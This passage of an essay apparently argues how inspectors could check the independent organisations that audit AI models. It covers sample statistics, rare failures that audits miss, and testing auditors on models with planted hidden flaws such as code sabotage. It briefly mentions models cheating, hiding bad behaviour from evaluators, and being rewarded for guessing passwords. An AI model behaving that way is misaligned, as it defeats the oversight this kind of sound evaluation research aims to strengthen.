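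The inspectors would need the legal right to publish without consent. Anthropic couldn't fully describe two other observations by its testing partners because it needed a third party's approval. Anthropic may well be right that both were less worrying than the incident it did report, but readers can't check that without a full description.

### One deficient audit in five

Suppose inspectors examine five of the IVO's audits and find one deficient. The deficiency rate is 20%, but the exact 95% interval for the IVO's underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, so the IVO could be excellent or terrible. A rival with no deficient audits out of five would have an interval from 0% to about 52%, so the results would give no good reason to prefer it.

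Reading every audit doesn't remove this problem. If the IVO did only five audits that year, inspectors would know exactly how many were deficient but still know little about how the IVO would perform next year. The PCAOB has the same difficulty with 64 audits at a large firm, and it is much worse with five.

Inspectors should therefore publish what they found in each audit and avoid ranking IVOs by deficiency rate. They can measure the quality of the work within a single audit much more precisely, because each audit contains thousands of tests. If inspectors reread 200 random transcripts and disagreed with the judge on 10 of them, the 95% interval for the judge's error rate would be about 2% to 9%. That is narrow enough to be useful, but it applies only to that audit.

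### Why a sound file doesn't show that the model is safe

Even if the IVO had made no mistakes, it could have missed a dangerous tendency that rarely appears. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in its audit of Mythos 5.1. If a model did something terrible in one session in 10,000, an audit of that size would miss it 66% of the time. With a million similar tasks a day, the model would do it about 100 times daily.

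The tests may also cover the wrong areas. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots in its audit, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together and languages other than English. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents. An inspector can confirm that an auditor ran its tests properly and still not know whether other tests would have found something worse.

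METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, since it might have learned to hide it. An audit file with no bad results could therefore come from a safe model or from one that was good at avoiding detection.

Inspectors could learn more by testing auditors on models already known to have or lack a particular flaw. Anthropic tests Claude in a similar way by planting errors in a dataset and checking whether the model reports them. A developer could train some models to have a hidden flaw, such as sabotaging code in certain circumstances, and mix them with similar models that don't have it. The IVO would audit them all without knowing which had the flaw.

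This would show how informative a clean report is. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a serious hidden flaw. One IVO detects 80% of flawed models and another detects only 20%, and both wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. The better IVO would give clean reports to 2 flawed models and 81 sound ones, so a model with a clean report from it would have a 2.4% chance of being flawed. The other would give clean reports to 8 flawed models and 81 sound ones, so the chance would be 9%. Its clean report would give the public almost no new information, since the chance was 10% before the audit. Inspecting the IVOs' files might not reveal this difference, because both might keep perfect files.

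Even a small trial could distinguish between these two. An IVO that usually detects 20% of flaws would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding at least eight out of ten. Full audits of 20 models would be expensive, but the trial could use small models. Inspectors could test the judge alone very cheaply by mixing 100 transcripts of known sabotage with the real ones and counting how many the judge caught.

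A planted flaw might be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and an IVO that suspected it was being tested might work harder than usual. Developers could help with the first problem by saving versions of a model in which a real fault appeared during training. Anthropic discovered, for example, that some exercises in the training of Mythos 5.1 had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords. That fault is now public, so inspectors would need faults that developers had found but not yet published.
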